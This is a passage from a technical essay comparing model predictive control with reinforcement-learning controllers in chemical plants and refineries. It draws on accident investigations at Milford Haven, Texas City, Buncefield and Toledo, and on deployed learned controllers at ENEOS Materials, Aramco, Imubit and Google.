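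Relying on MPC can also weaken operators' manual skills. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the manipulated variables once the controller is out of service. He adds that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations. Operators therefore have to take over when the plant is hardest to run, with little recent practice. A learned policy that ran the unit equally well would create the same problem.

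### Updating a model and retraining a policy

Zhu and Patwardhan describe updating an MPC on a crude oil distillation unit at Saudi Aramco's Ras Tanura refinery. The controller had 18 MVs, 6 DVs and 35 CVs. It had been running for almost five years, and changes to the plant in that time had made its model inaccurate. The test took four and a half days with software that moved all the MVs at once while the MPC kept running, compared with an estimated two to three weeks for a conventional test.

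The software graded each response by its uncertainty. After one day, 26% of the 124 responses it had found were in the top two grades. By the fourth day, it had found 169, and 51% were in those grades. The engineers stopped once the most important responses were accurate enough, and reviewed the new models thoroughly before using them. Forbes and colleagues consider such a review necessary even when software does the fitting, because engineers who don't know why a model has changed can't support the controller afterwards.

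Plants can often postpone this work. Kano and Ogawa write that MPC remains stable with model errors of about 50%, although its performance suffers. Zhu and Patwardhan suggest checking the model first with small sine waves. In a simulation, these increased the variation in the output by 22%, compared with about 200% in a normal plant test. But the check used 20,000 samples, which would take two weeks at one a minute. They also propose continually updating only a model of the disturbances, which change more often than the plant. In simulated switches from one crude oil to another, this halved the peak deviations even though the plant model's gains were 30% wrong.

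A policy may tolerate some ageing as well. Lawrence and colleagues mention early RL work in which control stayed robust despite noise and changes in the model. When a policy does need retraining, its simulator has usually aged too, so engineers need much the same new plant data as they would for an MPC. The additional computing is a small burden compared with days of testing on a refinery unit.

Rechecking a learned policy after a plant change is likely to take more work than rechecking an MPC model. If only the response to reflux has changed, an MPC engineer can replace that response and review the combinations of gains that include it. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the new policy may behave differently even in conditions that the plant change did not affect. Engineers would have to repeat all the tests that the old policy passed, including those with MVs switched off.

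*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) proposes a controller that avoids periodic updates by continuing to learn from the plant as it runs. This could make the plant test unnecessary, but the controller in service would soon differ from the one that engineers approved. Industry's experience with simpler self-adjusting controllers is mixed. Qin and Badgwell report that self-tuning PID controllers sold well, yet 17 of the 19 respondents in the Japanese survey said that their company did not use them. Kano and Ogawa attribute this partly to a "vague distrust" of a black box and partly to the lack of any advantage over methods that are easier to understand.

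Most chemical processes change slowly, as Forbes and colleagues point out, so a controller rarely needs to adapt from minute to minute. A plant could train a copy of the policy on recent data and install the copy only after it passes the full set of tests.

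## What plant accidents taught about control and protection

Some of the abnormal situations that MPC leaves to operators have ended in accidents, which investigators have reconstructed almost minute by minute. In each of the four accidents below, liquid overfilled a vessel while at least one reading in the control room was false. An MPC or a learned policy would have received the same readings.

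### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators tried to keep the catalytic cracker going. The outlet valve of one of its distillation columns was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so pumps kept adding liquid to a column that could not drain. The liquid overflowed through the relief system into the flare drum, which is meant to catch small amounts of liquid before gas goes to the flare. The drum overfilled too, and a corroded pipe at its outlet broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded about five hours after the storm. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

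In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, two operators received 275 alarms. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive alarms among the causes, along with a false valve indication, poor maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when it needed to be shut down. The refinery had also modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The operators' screens had no overview of the process. An overview might have shown them that liquid was entering a column but not leaving it.

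### Texas City, 2005

A similar overflow killed 15 people and injured 180 at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board describes the sequence of events in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. Its level transmitter covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. The operators had reported that it was inaccurate, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it before the start-up. Two alarms were supposed to sound at about 7.6 and 7.9 feet. During the night, the crew filled the tower to 13 feet, but only the first alarm sounded, and nobody noticed that the second had failed. The first alarm stayed on until the explosion, so it could give no new warning.

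The day shift resumed pumping liquid into the tower at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, after a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. The outflow meter showed 4,300 barrels a day when little or nothing was leaving, and the operator's screen did not show how much was going in. By 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the display showed 7.9 feet.

The displayed level had fallen during the morning, from 97% of the transmitter's range to 78%. The transmitter measured level by the buoyancy of a submerged weight. Once liquid covers the weight completely, adding more doesn't change the reading, which then depends only on the liquid's density. As the liquid warmed, it became less dense and the reading fell.

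Liquid ran over the top of the tower and down a pipe to the relief valves. The pressure there rose from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, and three valves opened as designed. But they discharged into a drum from the 1950s whose stack vented to the open air instead of a flare. The drum overflowed too, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 victims were in or near office trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

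The CSB attributes the disaster to failings at all levels of BP and warns against blaming only the broken instrument or the operator who missed it. BP cut budgets while equipment was in disrepair, and a supervisor signed off the alarm checks as complete when technicians had not tested most of the alarms.

### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, began to fill with petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), its level gauge stuck at about 3 a.m. By 5:20 a.m., when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres more had gone in without changing the reading. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded at about 6 a.m., injuring more than 40 people but killing nobody. Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures*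 (2011) puts the damage at more than $1.6 billion and notes that the gauge had stuck repeatedly since a service in August.

As a second protection, the tank had an independent high-level switch meant to stop the filling automatically, whatever the gauge showed. According to the British regulators' report, Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the switch did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the operating position. The people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for.

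The gauging system could also have exposed the fault. An operator could enter the intended movement of liquid, and the system would compare it with the measured level and raise an alarm if the two did not match. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that this function was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and that operators had not been using it properly.

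### Toledo, 2022

The accident at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, took almost 24 hours to develop. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces it to a drum that separated water from naphtha, a light flammable liquid, at the top of a crude oil distillation tower. The refinery had recently replaced the drum's water level instrument. With the new one, water began to spill into the naphtha at a reading of 69%, instead of 100% as before, and nobody had told the operators. On the evening of 19 September 2022, the reading rose to 69% and stayed there while water overflowed.

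The water raised the pressure in equipment downstream. The next morning, a relief valve there opened and closed so violently that a small drain pipe broke off. The crew shut down the leaking unit and took a gas treatment plant out of service, but left open a bypass between that plant and the refinery's fuel gas system. The crude tower kept running with only one outlet for its naphtha, and its pressure rose too high 11 times during the day shift. Managers discussed stopping the feed but decided against it.

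At 4:56 p.m. the evening shift began cutting the flow of light crude, about a third of the tower's feed, and it reached zero 14 minutes later. A pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude. The tower overheated, and the level in the naphtha drum jumped from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes. An operator opened a valve to send the excess to the idle gas plant. A tower there filled within about 14 minutes, and naphtha ran through the bypass into a drum that normally held only fuel gas. Two employees, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, were draining that drum to the ground when the vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., killing them both. At 7:04 the control room closed the valve that was feeding the overflow.

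One of the fuel gas drum's instruments calculated the liquid level from pressure, based on a density close to that of water. Naphtha has 72% of water's density, so the reading levelled off at about 67% even though the liquid had passed the top of the instrument's range. When the crew opened a bleed valve on the instrument, the reading fell to zero, as if the drum were emptying.

The refinery had identified three protections against this overflow: relief valves to protect the gas plant's tower from high pressure, shutdown systems to protect the furnaces downstream, and operators responding to alarms. Neither of the automatic protections stopped liquid from entering the tower. Designers had considered an interlock that would close the feed valve when the level was high, but a review team may have deleted it in 2016. Naphtha overflowed by the same route in 2019. Operators caught it in time,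 and the refinery added no automatic protection afterwards.

### How a controller responds to a false reading

MPC's bias correction can make a stuck sensor more dangerous. In the example column, the pressure drop settles at twice the feed and should stay at or below 10. Suppose the feed is 4.5 and the sensor sticks at the true pressure drop of 9. For simplicity, suppose also that the controller waits for the column to settle between moves.

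The controller raises the feed to 5, which should bring the pressure drop to 10. The sensor still reads 9, so the bias becomes −1 and the next feed target is 5.5. The feed then rises to 6, its maximum. The real pressure drop is now 12, but the screen still shows 9.

A learned policy may do less damage here. The rule discussed earlier,

u = 5 − 0.5(y − 10)

would raise the feed to 5.5 and leave it there, with a real pressure drop of 11, because it does not correct offsets. A policy built like a PID controller to remove them would push the feed to 6 as well.

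MPC does produce evidence of the fault. Without the bias correction, its model predicts 12 when the sensor reads 9, and the gap has grown with every move. An alarm on that gap would work much like the unused function at Buncefield. A learned policy would need a simulator running alongside it to provide the warning. Both checks depend on other measurements being right, and at Texas City the outflow meter was wrong too.

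A simple controller could have helped at Texas City even though the level reading was false. The start-up procedure called for an automatic loop to hold the level at 50% of the transmitter's range. Such a loop would have opened the outlet valve, because the reading was between 78% and 97%. But operators usually ran the tower well above 50% because they feared losing the flow to a furnace, and a loop set at 97% would have kept the valve shut as the reading fell. An MPC given the limits in the written procedure might therefore have drained the tower, while a policy trained on records of past start-ups might have learned the operators' habit.

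A limit also works only if the instrument is calibrated correctly. If an MPC at Toledo had been set to keep the water below 80%, it would not have acted, because the reading would have stopped at 69%. A policy trained before the refinery changed the instrument would have had the same problem.

### Start-ups and unfamiliar conditions

The CSB's Texas City report cites industry guidance that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. An MPC's model usually comes from tests around normal conditions, so it may be badly wrong when a tower is filling or has lost its cooling. Switching the MPC off stops it from acting on that model, but leaves operators with more to do by hand.

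RL could in principle do better, because a policy can practise thousands of start-ups on a simulator. But it is hard to build a simulator that includes the right conditions. At Toledo, the crude tower was running while the units around it were down, and the evening coordinator told the CSB that he had "never seen it operate like that". A useful simulator would have needed to model liquid flowing through a gas bypass and a level instrument giving false readings because of the liquid's density. The refinery had no simulator of the crude tower, even for training its operators.

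Simple limits on control moves can help even when no one has predicted the upset. The CSB suggests allowing changes of crude only in small steps or within certain ranges, except in emergencies. The evening shift removed 26,000 barrels a day of light crude in 14 minutes. With a limit of 500 barrels a day per minute, the same change would have taken 52 minutes. Both model predictive controllers and learned policies can work within such a limit, but it has no effect when an operator has switched the controller off and makes the change by hand.

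### More alarms than anyone can read

Industry guidance generally treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, a rate too high for one operator to handle. The alarm rates at both refineries were far higher.

| Period | Alarms | Average per 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 275 | 250 |
| Toledo, 6:50 a.m. to 6:49 p.m. | 3,712 | 52 |
| Toledo, 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 102 |
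| Toledo, worst 10 minutes of the evening shift | 281 | 281 |

At Toledo, six alarms accounted for almost half of the 765. The most frequent one warned of high flow to the fuel gas drum from the gas plant, where the liquid was coming from. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily silenced the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m., and an operator radioed the crew outside six or seven minutes later.

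Monthly statistics can hide this kind of overload. A common target is less than 1% of the time in alarm flood, which allows about seven hours a month, and all seven could fall on one shift. The Toledo console was in flood for 0.18% of ten-minute periods in January 2022, but for 69% on the day of the accident. The refinery's new owner now reviews alarm floods daily as well as monthly, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*.

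Alarm floods weaken the argument that a controller is safe because an operator can always override it. An operator who needs several minutes to respond to a high-priority alarm is unlikely to spot a bad setpoint among dozens. If the MPC switches off during the upset, the operator also has to take over its setpoints. One Toledo operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in". A learned policy that kept running would spare the operator some of that work, but nobody would have time to check its moves.

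Learned software might be more useful for sorting alarms. At Toledo, a program could have grouped the repeated alarms and pointed to the flow from the gas plant. Much of this can also be done without learning, using standard methods the CSB recommends, such as a short delay before an alarm repeats. The refinery could have used these methods more fully.

### Why protection has to be independent

A false reading can mislead the controller, the operator and the alarm if they share a sensor. At Texas City, the first high-level alarm used the same transmitter as the display. Protection with its own sensor and valve can still work when the shared reading is wrong. At Toledo, a separate level switch that closed the feed valve could have prevented the overflow, no matter who had opened the valve or why.

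The same neglect can disable two devices even when their hardware is separate. Buncefield had a gauge and an independent switch, and Texas City had a second alarm with its own sensor, but poor maintenance or testing left these backups useless. A full test, from the sensor to the valve or alarm, would have found either fault. The Buncefield Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* therefore emphasise high-integrity systems to keep liquid inside the tank. Accidents like these strongly influenced the later rules for designing and testing such systems.

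Protection also has to act early enough. The relief valves at Texas City opened correctly but sent the liquid somewhere dangerous. At Toledo, the furnace shutdown systems could respond only after naphtha had entered the fuel gas pipes.

The safety filters proposed for learned policies usually fail the test of independence. Suppose the column's sensor is stuck at 9, the real pressure drop is 12, and the policy proposes a feed of 6. The filter calculates

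0.8 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6

and allows the move, because 9.6 is below the limit of 10. With the correct reading, it would have calculated 12 and cut the feed. MPC would make the same mistake with the same sensor. A filter can reduce the number of bad moves in normal operation, but neither it nor MPC's limits can replace a separate shutdown system.

### The accident record of MPC and learned controllers

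None of these four investigations names an MPC or a learned controller as a cause. For Toledo, CSB blames the release of naphtha to the ground and lists the contributing factors as missing safeguards, the failure to shut down, poor handling of abnormal situations, alarm floods and a failure to learn lessons. A search centered on these four accidents found no other public report that names either type of controller as a cause. The search did not cover every national accident database, and companies keep most records of lesser incidents private. An investigator might also write "control system" without saying whether it included an MPC.

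The lack of known accidents is much stronger evidence of safety for MPC than for learned policies. Suppose each controller caused, on average, one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation. The 4,600 MPC applications that vendors reported in 1999 would cause four or five a year, and investigators would probably notice a pattern. Twenty learned controllers with the same accident rate would cause one every 50 years, so a few years without an accident would be almost no evidence that they were as safe as MPC.

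MPC's record mostly covers normal operation, because operators often switch MPC off during start-ups and upsets. The plants in that record also had trips and relief valves, which may have kept some MPC errors from becoming accidents. The record therefore supports using MPC only in plants with those protections.

The closest precedent for a fatal accident involving a self-adjusting controller comes from aviation. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had a control system that kept its gains as high as possible and lowered them when it detected oscillation. It had worked on more than 60 flights. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance, the pilot Michael Adams drifted off heading, probably because he misread an instrument, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the control system began a sustained pitching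 oscillation and did not lower its gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The parallel with process plants is limited because the X-15's controller moved the control surfaces directly and the pilot had only seconds to respond. A policy that changes setpoints once a minute leaves more time, and if engineers freeze its weights before installation, it cannot cause this kind of failure by adapting. The precedent applies more closely to policies that would keep learning in service, since dozens of successful flights had not shown how the X-15's controller would adapt after a spin.

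## Learned controllers that run real plants

The chemical company ENEOS Materials has run a distillation column with a learned policy for more than four years and reports no problems caused by the model. The column, in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Few learned controllers in the process industries are publicly documented in such detail, but nearly all the information comes from ENEOS Materials and from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller and sells the technology.

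### A column that operators still ran by hand

Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons it has to be separated from. The Yokkaichi column is heated by waste heat and steam. Steam costs money, so the operators wanted to use as much waste heat as they could. They also had to keep the liquid level steady, because swings reduced product quality. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset the balance.

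Operators managed this by adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article. Over 35 days, that comes to about 3,360 rounds of adjustments. Staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with APC.

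They describe those attempts only briefly, so it is unclear whether anyone tried a nonlinear MPC or gave the controller the outside temperature as a DV. Yokogawa (2022), describing the first long test, says that APC handles rapid vaporization and major changes in feed composition poorly, and both would be difficult for a linear model to handle.

ENEOS Materials chose this column because conventional control had failed there. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, said his team did not want to replace PID or APC where they worked well. The team looked for a process that needed frequent operator action, had useful data, and offered a worthwhile gain in stability, quality or energy. The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR.

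### How FKDPP learns from few trials

The column's policy comes from factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. A Yokogawa consultant interviewed in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) traces it to robotics, where an earlier version, KDPP, quickly trained robots with many moving parts. Each of the three parts of the name refers to a way of learning from less data.

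"Dynamic policy programming" limits how much one update can change the policy. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, explain that the algorithm measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual update of this kind is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(ηA)

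where A is the estimated advantage of a move over the others and η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy chooses among five valve changes with a probability of 20% each, and the first trial suggests that one of them is better than the rest by 1. With η = 1, the probability of that move rises to 40%. A method that always took the move with the highest estimate would jump to 100%. If the next trial suggests the opposite, the probability falls back to 20%, so one misleading trial does limited damage.

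The kernel is a function that scores how similar two states are. The algorithm estimates the value of a new state mainly from the most similar states it has already visited, so what it learns at a level of 48% also informs its moves at 49%. The published versions use these similarity scores where most recent RL uses a neural network.

"Factorial" refers to splitting up the choice of moves. Two valves with five possible changes each give 25 combinations, and ten such valves give almost 10 million. If the algorithm can treat each valve's choice separately, ten valves need only 50 values, but it may then overlook moves that work only in combination.

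Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a related algorithm on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. Without knowledge of the model, the algorithm learned a stable policy that performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller. This is a good result for RL, but it is little reason to replace a good model-based controller that is already in use. Some of the same researchers later worked on making the method easier to tune. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) reports an algorithm that keeps improving the policy even when its parameters are badly chosen.

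Takami and his co-authors tried KDPP on real equipment, a training rig in which water runs down through three tanks. The controller had to bring the lowest tank to a level of 30% by adjusting the valve that feeds the top one. Every two seconds it could change the valve by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points, and its reward was

R = 0.1(30 − |level − 30|)

Each trial began with the lowest tank empty and lasted 200 moves. The researchers compared a PID controller with two versions of the learned one, which differed in how often they read the six measurements.

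| Controller | Time to settle | Average level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 s | 29.96% |
| KDPP, one reading per move | Did not settle | 26.56% (± 11.95) |
| KDPP, four readings per move | 82 s | 31.36% (± 1.49) |

The better learned controller settled in less than half the time, with almost no overshoot. But it stayed about 1.4 points above the target on average, the kind of offset that the integral term in a PID controller removes. The PID controller overshot, but Takami and colleagues had tuned it with a 1942 rule known for aggressive settings, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap. The other learned controller failed only because it had fewer readings, a choice the designer makes before training.

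Yokogawa advertises that FKDPP learns in 30 trials. On the tank rig, 30 trials took 6,000 moves and about four hours. If a column needed the same number of moves at one every 15 minutes, training would take about two months, so even an algorithm that learns in so few trials needed a simulator at Yokkaichi.

### Six months of advice

Yokogawa built the simulator from the plant's design information and, according to Control Global, actual plant data. The policy learned in that simulator, using a reward that included knowledge of the process. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, says in the announcement of the controller's formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023) that reward design is the key to reinforcement learning. The consultant describes the reward as a set of coded boundaries, with a penalty that grows as the process moves away from the desired result.

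Engineers then checked the policy against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. Old records cannot show how the column would have responded to different moves, so this mainly tested whether the policy's moves looked sensible. The engineers also ran the policy on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the team found the policy's behavior hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

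The controller then ran in advisory mode for six months. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed only the ones they accepted into the DCS, so the trial produced the least evidence about the moves they found strangest.

According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". When the team closed the loop, it kept the policy within rule-based limits and left the existing alarms, interlocks and shutdown devices active. It also planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned, and operators could stop the policy at any time.

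The policy at Yokkaichi sets the two valves directly, whereas a typical MPC changes the setpoints of PID loops that keep running if the MPC fails. Stopping the policy returns the valves to ordinary DCS operation, which before 2022 meant that operators adjusted them by hand. This fallback works only if operators can still do that well, and some may not be able to after four years with little practice.

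### The telephone calls

The policy ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. During the run, operators called a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Operators evidently still found some of the policy's moves unfamiliar after six months of advice. The calls also suggest that they were reluctant to use the override on their own authority, although the safety case for the test depended partly on their doing so. In the same interview, staff said they had no worries about the AI because they could stop it, but they may have felt less confident of this at the controls.

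Staff now describe the policy's unexpected moves as a source of know-how. They say it can operate both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. It keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and staff are training a new model to try to reduce that to 2%. If the new model does not work, they will go back to the present one, which gives them a second fallback that does not depend on manual skill.

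The two companies resumed the test after a maintenance shutdown and extended it to about a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa wrote at the time that the same model could remain in use after changes made to the plant during the shutdown, but its later customer story describes a new, more stable version that began operating after the shutdown, in April 2022. The discrepancy matters because a model that still worked on the changed plant without adjustment would be much better evidence of robustness than one that engineers had just improved.

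By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, including further shutdowns. That is a long time for a learned controller, though still short for judging how often it might fail dangerously.

### What the 40% saving measures

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa report that the policy used 40% less steam than manual control. In a footnote to the 2023 announcement, they explain that the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not cover all the steam the column uses. They give no tonnage.

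The 40% saving compares the policy with the operators, not with MPC. If the operators used 10 tonnes of steam an hour to hold the level, the policy uses 6, and a well-designed MPC would have used 6.5, then the policy uses only about 8% less steam than MPC would. No one knows how much steam MPC would have used at Yokkaichi, because the attempts at APC there failed.

Some of the saving probably comes from automation itself, since a person who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes will usually keep more back-off than an automatic controller would need. Manual control was the right baseline for ENEOS Materials because it was the real alternative. A refinery that already runs its columns with MPC should expect to save much less than 40%.

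### Several policies at one gas plant

Yokogawa's next large installation is at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia run by the state oil company Aramco. Yokogawa announced it on 29 October 2025, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). The policies there control how the plant removes acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the acid gases in one column, and steam heat drives them out in another so that the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating more solution makes it easier to meet the specification for clean gas, but it takes more steam and pumping power.

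Several FKDPP policies share control of the unit. As at Yokkaichi, Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, evaluated them and then connected them to the plant's CENTUM VP control system, so that the existing safety functions still applied. It introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit after another, until they controlled the core process. This phased approach lets engineers see how policies on connected equipment interact before they add another. For example, if the first policy reduces the flow of solution, the second has to respond to the effect.

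Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, and much less manual intervention. The policies may be circulating less solution, which would explain the similar savings in amine and steam. MPC can make the same kind of saving by running closer to the specification. Yokogawa did not say what it compared the results with, but the drop in manual intervention suggests that operators had been doing some of the control by hand.

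Aramco and Yokogawa described the figures as preliminary, pending a detailed evaluation. More than a year later, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) still gave the same ranges and described them as first measurements.

Yokogawa's consultant also mentions a trial at a Japanese craft brewery, where FKDPP controlled the fermentation temperature and cut fermentation time from 336 hours to 240. A learned policy is less risky to try on a batch process like fermentation than on a continuous gas plant.

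### AI control as a standard function

Until recently, plants had to connect FKDPP to the control system from outside. The consultant describes a small program on a separate computer that exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a common industrial communication standard. In February 2023, Yokogawa also began to sell FKDPP as a service for its edge controllers, small industrial computers installed near the equipment. When Yokogawa released the previous generation of CENTUM in June 2025, Gas Processing News' *Yokogawa releases next generation of CENTUM VP integrated production control system* (2025) described the company as having already combined AI with CENTUM at a chemical plant.

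CENTUM R7.02, on sale since 19 November 2026, includes AI functions as standard. According to Le Fil IA, an automated French news service, an "AI control block" runs inside the field control station, the same computer that runs the PID loops. The block calculates control moves from a model that FKDPP produced, and operators monitor it on their usual screens as they would a PID loop. A second function, AI estimation, runs on a separate station. It estimates a quality such as a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, and displays how much each measurement contributes to the estimate.

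This removes some practical obstacles. The plant no longer needs a separate computer for the policy or a link that can fail, and operators don't have to learn new screens. The familiar display could also create false confidence, because engineers are used to roughly predicting what a PID loop will do next from its three tuning numbers, and displaying a learned policy in the same way doesn't make it any easier to predict.

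Yokogawa has supplied about 31,000 CENTUM systems in 120 countries, according to AZoRobotics' *Yokogawa to Release OpreX Universal Autonomous Control System R1.01* (2026). That figure measures the potential market rather than use, since R7.02 had been on sale for less than three weeks by early December 2026. Making AI control a standard function shortens integration but does little to shorten testing, because each unit still needs its own simulator, training and tests. The consultant estimates that a typical project takes one to two years, and says that modelling and engineering can go faster.

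He accepts that customers have good reason to hesitate, because they must keep their facilities running safely and without interruption. He says many first became comfortable with AI that only gave advice, and some are now moving to closed-loop control. ENEOS Materials followed the same path on a single column.

### Imubit's refinery controllers

Imubit reports many more installations than Yokogawa has publicly named. In *Myth busters*, Allison Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit, gives the company's own figure of over 100 closed-loop controllers in refining, chemicals and polymers, cement, and mining. That is about 2% of the number of MPC applications that vendors reported in 1999.

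Imubit trains two neural networks for each unit. The first learns a nonlinear model of the unit from its operating history, and process engineers guide the modeling choices to keep the model physically sensible. The second, the policy, learns by RL over millions of simulations on the first. In service, the policy runs on a computer at the plant and sends new values to the APC or the DCS every minute, within limits that the plant's engineers set.

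During training, Imubit adds noise so that the policy encounters many slight variations on past conditions. Buenemann argues that this makes the policy more robust to prediction errors than traditional MPC, but gives no measurements. The noise should help in conditions close to those in the records, but much less in conditions that earlier operators avoided, where offline training is usually weak.

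Buenemann also says that truly unfamiliar conditions arise no more often than a traditional controller needs maintenance, and that retraining can then run overnight. A cautious operator would still have to repeat the plant's tests on the new policy. According to Buenemann, several large energy companies already train their own controllers with Imubit's software without having hired AI specialists. If so, the skills shortage may be a smaller obstacle than it was a few years ago.

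### Power stations and cooling systems

Coal-fired power stations in China have also used learned controllers. *DeepThermal* (2022), by Xianyuan Zhan and colleagues, describes a system that uses offline RL to adjust combustion in a boiler, where fuel and air have to match closely. The researchers first fitted a simulator to the station's records, then trained the policy on a mixture of real and simulated data. They filtered out simulated data from states where the simulator was unreliable, to guard against the policy exploiting the simulator's errors.

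One learned controller was reportedly installed at four large power stations, and combustion efficiency rose by up to about half a percentage point in field tests. Operators appear to have applied the recommended settings themselves in those tests, which would make them closer to advisory mode than to closed loop. Even a gain this small can be valuable in a station that burns coal all day.

Zhan and other colleagues later applied offline RL to the air cooling of a working data centre, this time in closed loop. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this cut the cooling system's energy use by 14–21% over 2,000 hours of experiments without violating the safety limits.

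The best-known work on cooling comes from Google's DeepMind laboratory. In 2016 it announced that using its neural networks' recommendations had cut the energy for cooling Google's data centres by up to 40%. In 2018 it described a version that acted by itself. Every five minutes, the networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the software selected those that would use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system checked the actions again before carrying them out, and operators could exit AI control at any time. The average energy saving was about 30%.

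A controller that predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the best ones is closer to MPC with a learned model than to a learned policy. Google researchers called their controller MPC in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). It learned a model of the temperatures and airflow on a server floor from a few hours of exploration, and cooled the floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers. This famous success for AI in industrial control is therefore also partial evidence for MPC.

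DeepMind and Google later worked with the equipment maker Trane to test RL on the cooling systems of two commercial sites outside Google, and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Cooling is an easier place to start than a refinery because a bad control action usually makes a building or server room too warm, and people have some time to correct it.

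### Whether any replaced a working MPC

The table compares the installations. In the last two rows, the baseline is the performance of the same equipment before the new controller.

| Installation | What the controller may move | Limits | Fallback | Baseline for the savings | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | Two valves | Rule-based limits; existing interlocks | Ordinary DCS operation; previous model | Manual control | Since January 2022 |
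| Aramco Fadhili, acid gas removal | Core process of the unit | Existing safety functions | Existing control system | Not stated | Announced October 2025 |
| Imubit, over 100 controllers | Values in the APC or DCS, every minute | Set by plant engineers | APC or DCS underneath | Not stated | Varies by site |
| DeepThermal, four power stations | Combustion settings | Limits included in training | Operators | Earlier operation | Reported in 2022 |
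| Google data centres | Cooling equipment, every five minutes | Checked by the AI and again locally | Local control system | Earlier operation | Autonomous version announced in 2018 |

Most of these controllers first learned from simulators or records, and other software or people could stop them from making a dangerous move. The controllers at Yokkaichi and Google gave advice before they acted alone. The owners also chose jobs where a poor move would mostly waste energy or product. None of the controllers replaced the safety system.

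None of these learned controllers is known to have replaced an MPC that was working well. ENEOS Materials avoided doing so, and Yokogawa's consultant calls FKDPP a complement to PID and APC. At Google, the learned model in one study replaced PID controllers. Where Imubit's policy writes to the APC, it gives targets to the existing MPC, much as an economic optimizer would. Where it writes directly to the DCS, it may well have replaced an MPC at some sites, but Buenemann names no such site and gives no before-and-after figures.

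This pattern fits the expectation that learned controllers would succeed first on units that MPC handles badly or has never controlled. But ENEOS Materials did not start with a good simulator, so Yokogawa had to build one. That work could be justified more easily in a subsidized demonstration than in an ordinary project on a single column.

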